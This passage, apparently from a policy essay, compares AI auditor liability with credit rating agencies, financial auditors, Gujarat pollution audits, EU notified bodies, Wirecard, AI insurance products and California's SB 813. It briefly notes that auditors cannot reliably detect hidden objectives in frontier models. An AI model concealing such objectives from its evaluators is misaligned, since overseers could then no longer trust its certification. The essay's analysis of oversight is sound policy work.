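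Ratings became harsher after the Act. The odds that a bond would be rated speculative (below investment grade) were 1.19 times as high as before. The odds of a false warning, meaning a speculative rating on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high, and the probability of one rose by about 14 percentage points. Investors also seemed to learn less from downgrades. A downgrade cut the price of a company's bonds by 1.02% on average before the Act and by 0.65% afterwards. Upgrades moved prices about as much as before.

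The effects were strongest in industries where Fitch, the smaller rival of Moody's and Standard & Poor's, has little business. Earlier research had found that the two larger agencies guard their reputations more carefully in those industries. In the quarter of industries with the lowest Fitch share, the odds of a false warning rose more than eightfold, compared with 1.35-fold elsewhere. Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that the agencies lowered their ratings to protect themselves, regardless of what they knew about the companies.

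The findings have weaknesses, some of which the researchers acknowledge. The study compares ratings before and after the change without an unaffected group of agencies as a control, and the economy recovered over the same period. In the raw data, the average rating improved from just below investment grade to just above it, and false warnings fell from 44.8% of ratings to 39.2%. The opposite result appears only after the researchers adjust for companies' finances, so it depends on that adjustment being right.

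The definition of a false warning is also very broad. If an agency gives 100 bonds a speculative rating because it expects four of them to default within a year, and four do, it has judged the risk exactly, yet 96 of its ratings count as false warnings. The measure therefore mostly counts how many bonds got a speculative rating, and adds less to the finding that ratings fell than it seems to. Dimitrov and colleagues call their definition stringent and got the same result when they allowed two years for a default, but the two-year version has the same problem.

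More important for the case for liability, the study could not have shown a drop in dangerously generous ratings, the error that the Act was meant to reduce, because no bond in its sample defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating. The sample also left out mortgage products, whose generous ratings caused the crisis, because the market for them had changed too much.

Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2018), in *The Rules of the Rating Game*, dispute this conclusion using a longer sample of about 6,500 rating changes from 2003 to 2014. They separate the years before the crisis from the crisis itself, when downgrades moved prices most. The earlier study's "before" period combines the two, so the later drop in price reactions might only reflect the end of the crisis. Compared with the calm years before the crisis, downgrades of non-financial companies became more informative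 after the Act, with the average price fall growing from 0.70% to 1.10%. Downgrades of financial companies became less informative, with the average price fall shrinking from 0.45% to 0.24%.

Jankowitsch and colleagues attribute the split to how hard a company is to assess. Banks have complicated balance sheets, so finding out their true condition takes an agency more work. This fits the models, in which liability leads to little extra care if a careful examination finds few faults. For AI, this suggests that liability would increase an auditor's care more when testing a narrow hiring tool than when searching a frontier model for hidden objectives.

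A later study, *The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies' Reliance* (2022), found that agencies began to wait for more quarters of good financial results before upgrading a company, mainly in industries where lawsuits are common. The upgrades they then granted were less likely to be reversed or followed by a default. Downgrades hardly changed. An agency that fears lawsuits over generous ratings has reason to check upgrades more carefully, but not downgrades.

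If only its client can sue it, an EU notified body has reason to approve doubtful systems. Rating agencies had the opposite incentive, because only the people who relied on their ratings were likely to sue. Making notified bodies liable to victims as well would balance the risks of approving and refusing only if providers could win damages for careless refusals. Otherwise, a body's safest course would be to refuse anything unusual.

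The harsher ratings harmed companies that had done nothing wrong. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that low-rated companies, which suffer most from a further downgrade, cut their borrowing and investment after the Act compared with similar unrated companies.

None of these studies isolates the effect of liability, because the Act made several other changes. It required regulators to stop tying their rules to credit ratings, which made a generous rating less valuable. *The Game Changer* (2021) reports that after the Act, companies with bonds close to the investment-grade line were less likely to buy a third rating, typically from Fitch, to get over it. The Act also removed an exemption that had let companies share unpublished information with agencies, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects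 the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017) explains. The agencies expected this to change little, but if they did lose information, their downgrades would have been less informative to investors even without any fear of lawsuits. The threat of lawsuits may also have been weaker than it looked in 2010, since Langenbucher notes that the easier standard for investors' claims turned out to be limited in practice.

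### Financial auditors

American states differ in who may sue a careless auditor, so researchers can compare auditors who work under the same accounting rules but face different legal risks. One measure is how often auditors issue a going-concern warning, a paragraph expressing doubt that the company will survive the next year. Clients dislike the warning because it alarms lenders. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* reports that auditors gave it to financially troubled companies more often in states where outsiders can more easily sue and where one defendant may have to pay the other defendants' shares of the damages.

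States with tougher liability might also have weaker companies or stricter auditors for other reasons, so the researchers looked at two states that suddenly protected auditors, California through the *Bily* ruling in 1992 and New Jersey through a statute in 1995. Auditors in those states became less willing to give the warning, relative to auditors elsewhere over the same years. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of states, and it shows that auditors respond to the risk of being sued by strangers. It is less clear whether investors were better served, because many companies survive after a warning, and an auditor can add one to protect itself, just as a rating agency can lower a rating.

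Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan (2020), in *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability*, studied shareholders' lawsuits against auditors since a 1995 federal law made such suits harder. Over time, shareholders brought fewer cases, judges dismissed more of them, and recent settlements were smaller. To check whether better audits explained these changes, the researchers looked at companies that had to make severe corrections to their published accounts. Even at these companies, shareholders became significantly less likely to sue the auditor.

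One study examines whether lawsuits after bad audits fell because of a series of Supreme Court judgments, beginning with *Central Bank* in 1994, that narrowed who can be sued for securities fraud. An auditor's liability can shrink a great deal without any legislature deciding to reduce it. But the study measures lawsuits, so it does not show whether bad audits became more common.

In some states, an auditor sued by an outsider cannot use the client's own negligence as a defence unless that negligence interfered with the audit. Several states rejected this rule between 2000 and 2015, which moved legal risk from auditors to clients. Temple University's *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality* reports that Hyun Jong Park and colleagues found clients in those states paid higher audit fees and less often had to correct their accounts afterwards. Park and colleagues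 infer that companies facing more legal risk buy better audits.

Corrections are an imperfect measure, because a company corrects only the errors that somebody finds. Still, higher fees and fewer corrections suggest that auditors did more work. Similarly, an AI vendor that is liable alongside its auditor has a reason to pay for a thorough audit instead of buying the cheapest one and leaving the blame with the auditor.

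Some audit firms have reduced their partners' liability by changing legal form. In a traditional partnership, a large judgment can take the partners' houses and savings. A limited-liability partnership protects the personal property of partners who had no part in the bad audit, though the firm's assets remain exposed. Lennox and Li (2012), in *The Consequences of Protecting Audit Partners' Personal Assets from the Threat of Liability*, studied British audit firms that switched to the limited form. Firms tended to switch as their exposure to lawsuits grew. Lennox and Li found no evidence that audits got worse afterwards, that fees fell or that the firms lost publicly listed clients.

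Firth, Mo and Wong (2012), in *Auditors' Organizational Form, Legal Liability, and Reporting Conservatism*, found a different result in China, where auditors in partnerships with unlimited liability were more likely to qualify their opinions than those in limited companies. Firms may have chosen the form that suited their habits, so liability may not have caused the difference. Firm size could also explain why the two countries' results differ. A big British firm still had its capital and reputation to lose after the switch to limited liability, whereas a small firm with few assets may have little at risk except its partners' property. The three-person firm that tested the hiring tool in the Munich example is much closer to the second case, and if it is a limited company, a large judgment can cost its owners little more than the business.

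### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on certifiers comes from a randomised trial that changed their pay and supervision but not their liability. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chooses and pays its auditor, as most AI vendors do.

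Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly moved 233 of 473 such factories to a new system for two years. They assigned each of the 233 an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee high enough to cover the real cost of the measurements. Independent engineers repeated the auditor's measurements at about a fifth of the factories, chosen at random. In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how closely its figures matched the engineers' figures.

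The engineers also visited factories that had stayed under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were making up numbers that met it.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a polluting factory as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so they were able to measure pollution accurately under the old system too. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most reason to fear the regulator once it had accurate figures.

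Because every factory in the new system got the whole package, the trial cannot cleanly separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, repeated measurements and accuracy pay. The rechecks probably contributed a good deal. If an auditor invents ten readings and engineers independently recheck one reading in five, they have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of rechecking at least one invented reading. Lawsuits by injured people seldom detect false reports at close to that rate.

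The trial most clearly supports those who, like Langenbucher, would rely on rules about independence and governance. No auditor in either group faced a new threat of damages, so the trial does not show that liability fails. It does suggest that dishonest reports have a cheaper remedy than liability, provided that someone other than the client pays the auditor and someone repeats a sample of the work. The accuracy pay in the second year also resembles Cunningham's proposal to reward financial gatekeepers for good work instead of adding another penalty for bad work.

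If the same system were applied to hiring tools, a city might choose the auditor from a list, pay it from a levy on vendors and have a second firm rerun one audit in five. This would catch an auditor that never ran its tests or that softened the results, but not a defect that neither firm knew how to look for. An auditor that lacked the necessary skill would also keep making the same honest mistakes.

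### Notified bodies after PIP

After the PIP scandal, the EU tightened the rules for notified bodies, the organisations that certify medical devices. From 2013, inspectors from the Commission and other member states joined national authorities in examining them. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 required every notified body to apply for a new designation under stricter conditions on staff and expertise.

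Many bodies left the business or had to stop certifying. About 80 held designations for medical devices in the early 2010s, and fewer than 60 did by 2018. The first designation under the new Regulation came in January 2019, and only 20 bodies had one when the Regulation started to apply in May 2021. The number rose to about 50 by 2025.

The Commission reported that by October 2022 manufacturers had applied for 8,120 certificates under the new rules, but notified bodies had issued only 1,990. A survey that year by MedTech Europe, the industry's association, found that certification took 13 to 18 months on average, about twice as long as before, and that roughly half of manufacturers were giving the EU lower priority for new products. Manufacturers also complained of much higher fees and paperwork costs. These companies wanted more time, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But the EU's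 legislators accepted that devices could disappear from hospitals, and in March 2023 they extended the deadline for older devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk class.

All the bodies faced the new designation procedure at once, with its inspections and staffing rules. British bodies also lost their EU status when the United Kingdom left the single market, and some products that had not needed a notified body now did. Liability is a poor explanation for the departures, since most came before any final judgment against TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland itself stayed despite the lawsuits and obtained a designation under the Regulation.

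The episode does show that a certification market may have little spare capacity. When a certificate is compulsory, the bodies that remain can take longer and charge more, and whoever set the deadline comes under pressure to postpone it, as the SEC did in 2010. The EU postponed its high-risk requirements for AI before many notified bodies existed. A rule that drove several bodies out of certifying biometric systems would therefore have a larger effect than it had on medical devices, where dozens of bodies were already working.

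The effect of the tightening on device safety is harder to measure. The bodies that left may well have been the careless ones, in which case the reform worked as intended. But patients also lose when a useful device arrives late, and nobody records those losses the way a hospital records a ruptured implant.

### What AI certification shares with these settings

In Gujarat, the reform worked because an engineer could measure the same chimney again and compare the result with the auditor's figure. A credit rating can't be checked this way, because even a perfect judgement that a bond has a 4% chance of default looks wrong for the 96 in 100 such bonds that don't default. AI certificates differ in whether they can be checked by measuring again, whether certifiers deal with the same parties repeatedly, and whether anyone discovers the errors later.

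| What the certifier vouches for | Can a second examiner check it? | Does the certifier meet the same parties again? | Do errors come to light later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's credit | Only on average, over many ratings | Yes, a few agencies rate the same companies for years | Yes, when a company defaults |
| A company's accounts | Mostly, from the records | Yes, usually every year | Often, through corrections or bankruptcy |
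| A factory's emissions | Yes, if the second visit comes soon | Yes, every year | Only if somebody measures again |
| A breast implant | Yes, by testing the gel | Yes, for the life of the certificate | Yes, but after years |
| A hiring tool's average scores for men and women | Yes, if the same version is still available | Often, where the law requires a yearly audit | Rarely, because applicants see only their own result |
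| A frontier model's lack of hidden objectives | Not reliably | Yes, a few evaluators and a few developers | Perhaps only after an incident |

Narrow AI tests are easier to recheck than smoke measurements. Emissions change from hour to hour, so a second measurement never captures quite the same thing. A stored copy of a model with fixed settings can be tested on the same 500 pairs of CVs three years later, and any difference beyond random variation needs an explanation. That advantage disappears if the provider deletes the version, as OpenAI said it had deactivated the main model in the Hugging Face incident, or runs the second test on a server that only it controls. A broad claim such as "this model is safe" can't be rechecked in the same way, because two competent examiners may disagree about what would count as a wrong answer.

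Repeated dealings help only if the certifier wants to please the right party. Gujarat's auditors dealt with the same factories year after year, which gave them a reason to report low pollution readings so they could earn next year's fee. Shore points out that most financial audits also run over several years, which lets an auditor learn where a client is weak and adjust its fee to the risk. AI auditors can learn the same things, but for the few firms that evaluate frontier models, a single developer may be too large a client to lose.

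Hiring tools differ most from bonds in how errors come to light. A company's default makes news, and anyone can look up who had rated the company, but a rejected applicant seldom learns that anything went wrong. An authority would have to set up a way to find errors, for instance by making employers keep the tools' rankings and comparing them with the auditor's report a year or two later.

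## Insurance, caps and certificates that shield the certified company

Even when somebody exposes a wrong certificate, the certifier seldom pays for all the harm. If the law or a contract caps its liability, the claimant bears the loss above the cap. If the certifier has insurance, the insurer pays up to the limit of the policy and recovers the cost through premiums. Some American bills have also proposed letting the certified company use its certificate as a defence in court, which can leave an injured person with nobody to collect from.

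### German caps after Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, filed for insolvency in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion was missing from its accounts. Ernst & Young (EY) had approved those accounts for years. At the time, German law capped an auditor's liability for negligence, even gross negligence, at €4 million per audit of a listed company.

Legislators raised the limits in July 2021. According to Baker McKenzie's *The impact of the FISG for auditors in Germany* (2021), the cap is now €16 million for listed companies, €4 million for unlisted banks and insurers, and €1.5 million for other companies. The cap does not apply if the auditor of a listed company is grossly negligent.

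Only the audited company can claim this money. Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders on how to vote, notes that the reform left shareholders generally without a claim of their own. They benefit indirectly only if the company is solvent. About 50,000 Wirecard shareholders filed claims worth €8.5 billion in the insolvency, alongside roughly €7 billion from other creditors, according to Deloitte Legal (2025). In November 2025 the Federal Court of Justice ranked the shareholders behind the other creditors, so the shareholders will probably get nothing from the estate.

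Wirecard's insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, sued EY for €1.5 billion in December 2023, as PYMNTS reported. The higher caps came too late for the disputed accounts, which cover 2014 to 2018. Under the old cap, Jaffé could recover at most €20 million for five careless audits, a little over 1% of the claim, so to recover more he needs to prove that EY broke its duties deliberately. One promising piece of evidence is that in March 2017 EY told Wirecard in writing, twice, that it had too little proof of some revenues, and threatened to qualify its opinion, but issued a clean one on 5 April (heise online's *Wirecard scandal*). The Federal Court of Justice has since ordered EY to open much of its file to Jaffé, because a client is entitled to an account from the firm it hired. Investors can't rely on that right because they have no such contract with EY.

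The investors' own cases have stalled on procedural questions. German courts can bundle investors' lawsuits over false market information into one model case. In February 2025 Bavaria's highest court excluded the claims against EY from the Wirecard model case because Wirecard's managers, not EY, had published the accounts. Knauth's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026) reports that the Federal Court of Justice rejected appeals by the model claimant and more than a thousand others. Gesetze Bayern, the state's legal database, dates the order to 26 March.

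Investors can still sue EY for breaching its audit duties, and *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026) reports that their lawyers want to resume the suspended suits. In February, a bank that lent to Wirecard won the right to pursue EY without waiting for the model case. Glade Michel Wirtz's *Zum Anwendungsbereich des KapMuG* (2026) adds that the current version of the model-case law expressly covers audit opinions. Future investors will therefore have a better procedure, but they will still need a legal ground for their claims, such as the rule on deliberate harm contrary to good morals.

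The reform gives auditors more reason to fear lawsuits from their clients, which helps when a company's new managers or its administrator want to sue, but it does little for outsiders. A statement on the draft law from the University of Cologne (2021) argued that legislators should also consider making the financial regulator liable for gross failures. Liability is supposed to encourage careful checking and compensate losses, and both purposes apply as much to a public supervisor as to an auditor.

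No statute caps an AI auditor's liability, but its contract usually does. A contractual cap binds the client but not a third party with her own claim, though the firm may not have the money to pay her. A cap weakens the incentive to examine carefully only if it is low enough. In the earlier example, where a false certificate does €10 million of harm, a €16 million cap changes nothing, but a €1.5 million cap leaves the certifier with too little at stake to pay for a proper examination.

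### What insurers cover and exclude

A certifier's professional liability insurance covers careless work. It normally excludes deliberate harm, and German policies usually also exclude knowing breaches of duty. A body that issues a courtesy certificate, knowing that it examined nothing, may therefore have no cover for it. Its victims would then depend on the firm's own assets, even though its conduct was worse than carelessness. Notified bodies must have insurance, but private AI auditors need none.

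Insurers have also begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wordings for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. Under the broadest, a company's general liability policy does not cover bodily injury, property damage or advertising injury arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an "absolute" exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that applies to claims based on anyone's use, development or deployment of AI. That clause might make little difference to an ordinary consultancy, but it would leave an AI auditor with almost no cover, because every claim against the auditor would arise from a client's AI.

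The largest developers have trouble buying enough insurance too. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both considered using investors' money to pay claims.

Insurers can cope with large losses if the losses are independent, and AI losses may not be. Suppose an insurer has €50 million to pay claims and sells 100 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a €10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the chance that claims exceed €50 million in a year is about 1 in 1,900. If all 100 customers have built their products on one model, and a bad update would harm them all at once, the insurer has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a €1 billion bill. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the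 insurer is much more likely to run out of money in the second. This is why an insurer may cover one clinic's app but refuse to cover the model it runs on.

### Do insurers inspect better than auditors?

An insurer has one clear advantage over an auditor paid by the client because it loses money when it overlooks a fault. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because explosions were expensive. Insurers also helped pay to establish Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), argue from examples like these that insurers can regulate safety better than governments in many areas.

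Other evidence is less encouraging. For *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people who sell and manage insurance for company directors. They found that insurers did little to monitor the companies they covered, even though they paid for shareholders' lawsuits. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz point out that competitors may benefit when an insurer pays for safety research or a thorough inspection, since the customer can take its improved product to a cheaper insurer the next year. Cyber insurers have a mixed record. Many relied on questionnaires until ransomware losses rose around 2020, then began to require basic measures such as a second login step.

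An insurer of AI agents has few past claims to learn from and faces the same limits on access and method as an auditor, whereas a boiler inspector knew what a corroded plate looked like and had records of earlier explosions. A low policy limit also gives the insurer less reason to examine the system. In the earlier certification example, an examination that costs €150,000 and finds seven faults in ten would save the provider's insurer €210,000 in claims if the policy covered the full €10 million of damage. With a limit of €2 million it would save €42,000, so the insurer would do better to skip the examination and charge for the risk. Insurers also have no reason to look for harm that they don't cover or that nobody reports.

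### Policies tied to a standard and an audit

Some recent products combine an audit with insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in July 2025, published a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. Outside auditors test an agent against the standard, and the results help determine the terms of the insurance. Early in 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, announced a policy of this kind for its voice agents after tests that simulated thousands of attacks on them.

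Combining certification with insurance improves on a plain audit because somebody stands to pay if the agent fails, but how much it improves depends on who pays. In new lines of insurance, the firm that designs and sells the policy often earns a commission while another insurer carries the losses. That seller wants many certified customers, as an auditor does, and only the insurer carrying the losses has the boiler company's reason to be strict.

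Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling AI liability cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London in spring 2025. It assesses a model before the policy starts, and the policy pays out if the model later performs worse than it did in that assessment. Armilla told the Financial Times that its policy would have covered Air Canada's chatbot only if the chatbot had performed worse than expected.

Under such a policy, the Leipzig firm whose medical app got worse after a silent update would have a good claim. The maker of the Munich hiring tool would not, because its tool penalised gaps in CVs from the first day. The cover is therefore strongest for deterioration, which a later test can measure, and weakest for defects the assessor missed.

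### California's SB 813

A developer might also submit to inspection in return for protection in court. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in California in 2025 with backing from Fathom, an AI policy organisation. Under the bill, the attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the developer could defend itself by showing that the system was certified at the time, according to the official summary on LegiPlex's *California 2025-2026 Regular Session*. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this civil immunity.

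The organisations owed their obligations mostly to the state. They had to withdraw certificates from systems that fell short and report every year to the legislature and the attorney general. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* adds that they had to be financially independent and that a designation lasted three years. The sanction for a poor certifier was losing its designation. The bill gave injured people no claim against the certifier, so they had only ordinary negligence law to rely on. It also did not set a level of access to the model. Each organisation would describe in its own plan how it meant to audit models and get developers to disclose risks.

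The protection shrank as the bill moved through the legislature. By May 2025 a certificate only created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a claimant could rebut (California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025)). This is much weaker than it sounds, because anyone who sues for negligence already has to prove a lack of care. The presumption mainly gives a jury another reason to side with the developer. It would be of little use against a strict liability claim, which does not depend on whether the developer took care.

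The bill stalled that year. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom would try again in California and elsewhere, with a different kind of legal protection. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), the January 2026 version proposed a state commission on AI standards and renamed the certifiers "independent verification organizations". A later analysis for the California Assembly defined their work as checking whether a system complies with state law, or assessing it against an advanced safety standard.

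The Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August 2026 (LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026)), and the governor signed it on 9 September (GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026)). The law mainly sets up a system for registering verifiers. The special defence for developers was apparently removed before the bill became law. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to certify organisations, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on McNerney's website. The agency can also suspend or end a registration.

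Developers do not have to hire a verifier, so a verifier's access will depend on its contract, as any private auditor's does. BSA, a software industry association, noted that verification was voluntary when it objected to the bill in August, but thought the scheme premature because California had not decided which uses of AI need an audit.

Virginia also enacted a law on independent verification organisations this year, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Going by its title, the law refers the subject to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which studies policy for the legislature, so it does not seem to settle what a verifier may see or whom it must compensate.

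### Licensed private regulators

The idea behind these bills goes back at least to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. The paper proposes that a government set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would supervise them and withdraw licences from those that failed.

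Clark and Hadfield argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies should not regulate themselves. They propose that licensed private regulators compete for AI companies as clients. Because competition could reward the most lenient regulator, the government would measure results, and a regulator whose clients caused more accidents than another's could lose its licence. This would work for crashes of driverless cars, which are easy to count, but much less well for unfair rankings of job applicants.

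SB 813 kept the private regulators but made them optional, relying on the promise of protection in court instead of a legal duty to hire one. Supporters of the original bill had a good reason for that trade. A developer can normally ignore an auditor that asks awkward questions, but a certifier that can grant a valuable defence could withhold it until the developer provided training data, staff interviews and repeated tests. Senator Jerry McNerney's office also stressed that the standards would be public and the certificates revocable. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed a narrower exchange, in which certified developers would be protected from claims over their customers' misuse of a model.

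Critics can reply that a complete defence is worth most to careless developers. Suppose a certificate costs $300,000. A careful developer that expects to pay $100,000 in claims has no financial reason to buy one. A careless developer that expects to pay $2 million gains from applying even if the certifier would reject it half the time. A defence also ends lawsuits before victims can obtain the developer's records, so fewer faults become public and a careless certifier keeps its reputation.

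American medical device law has tied protection to the depth of the examination. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over devices that had gone through the Food and Drug Administration's full approval process, which took the agency an average of 1,200 hours per application. In 1996 the Court had let claims go ahead over a device cleared by a shorter procedure, which took about 20 hours. A person injured by a fully approved device still bears the loss if the agency missed the defect, but the agency has at least examined the device thoroughly. The original SB 813 promised its defence without setting any comparable minimum for the examination.

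### A fault the certifier could not examine

Suppose a developer sells an AI system that tells people with diabetes how much insulin to take. A certifier tests it for 20 working days through newly created accounts and finds the advice sound. After about 60 days with the same patient, however, the system starts giving too much weight to old readings and recommends dangerous doses. Twenty patients are injured, with damages of $500,000 each. The developer's logs from a pilot study had shown the problem, but the certifier never received them.

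The certifier could not have seen the fault in the time it had. If its report stated how long it tested and what it had not seen, it was probably not careless, and it owes the patients nothing. Whether they recover the $10 million then depends on what protection the certificate gives the developer. The table also shows a variant in which the logs held no sign of the fault and nobody could have found it.

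| Rule | If the developer ignored its own logs | If nobody could have found the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate as a complete defence (SB 813, March 2025) | The patients bear the loss | The patients bear the loss |
| Presumption of reasonable care (SB 813, May 2025) | The developer pays, if the patients obtain the logs | The patients lose in negligence, but may win in strict liability if the court treats the software as a product |
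| No special protection | The developer pays, if the patients obtain the logs | As with the presumption |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The developer pays | The developer pays, unless it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect and the state allows that defence |

In a negligence case, the complete defence changes the outcome only in the middle column, where the developer was careless. A careful developer would have won anyway, though the defence would have spared it legal costs and the risk of a mistaken verdict. Revoking the certificate afterwards would not help these patients either, since the defence in the original bill depended only on whether the system was certified when they were injured.

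Legislators could keep the incentive and avoid this result by protecting a developer only against claims over behaviour that the certifier examined. The insulin certificate would then cover the first 28 days of use, and a developer that wanted protection for longer periods would have to allow longer tests. A developer that withheld relevant records would lose the protection. Courts would sometimes find it difficult to decide whether an injury came from behaviour the certifier had examined, but the certificate would at least describe what was examined.

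A fund could also pay victims. In 1986 the US Congress largely shielded vaccine makers from lawsuits and set up a compensation programme financed by a tax on each dose. If the insulin system had 200,000 users, a levy of $50 per user would pay the twenty patients in full. But a flat levy would charge careful and careless developers the same rate, so it would do nothing for safety unless the rate rose with each developer's record of claims.
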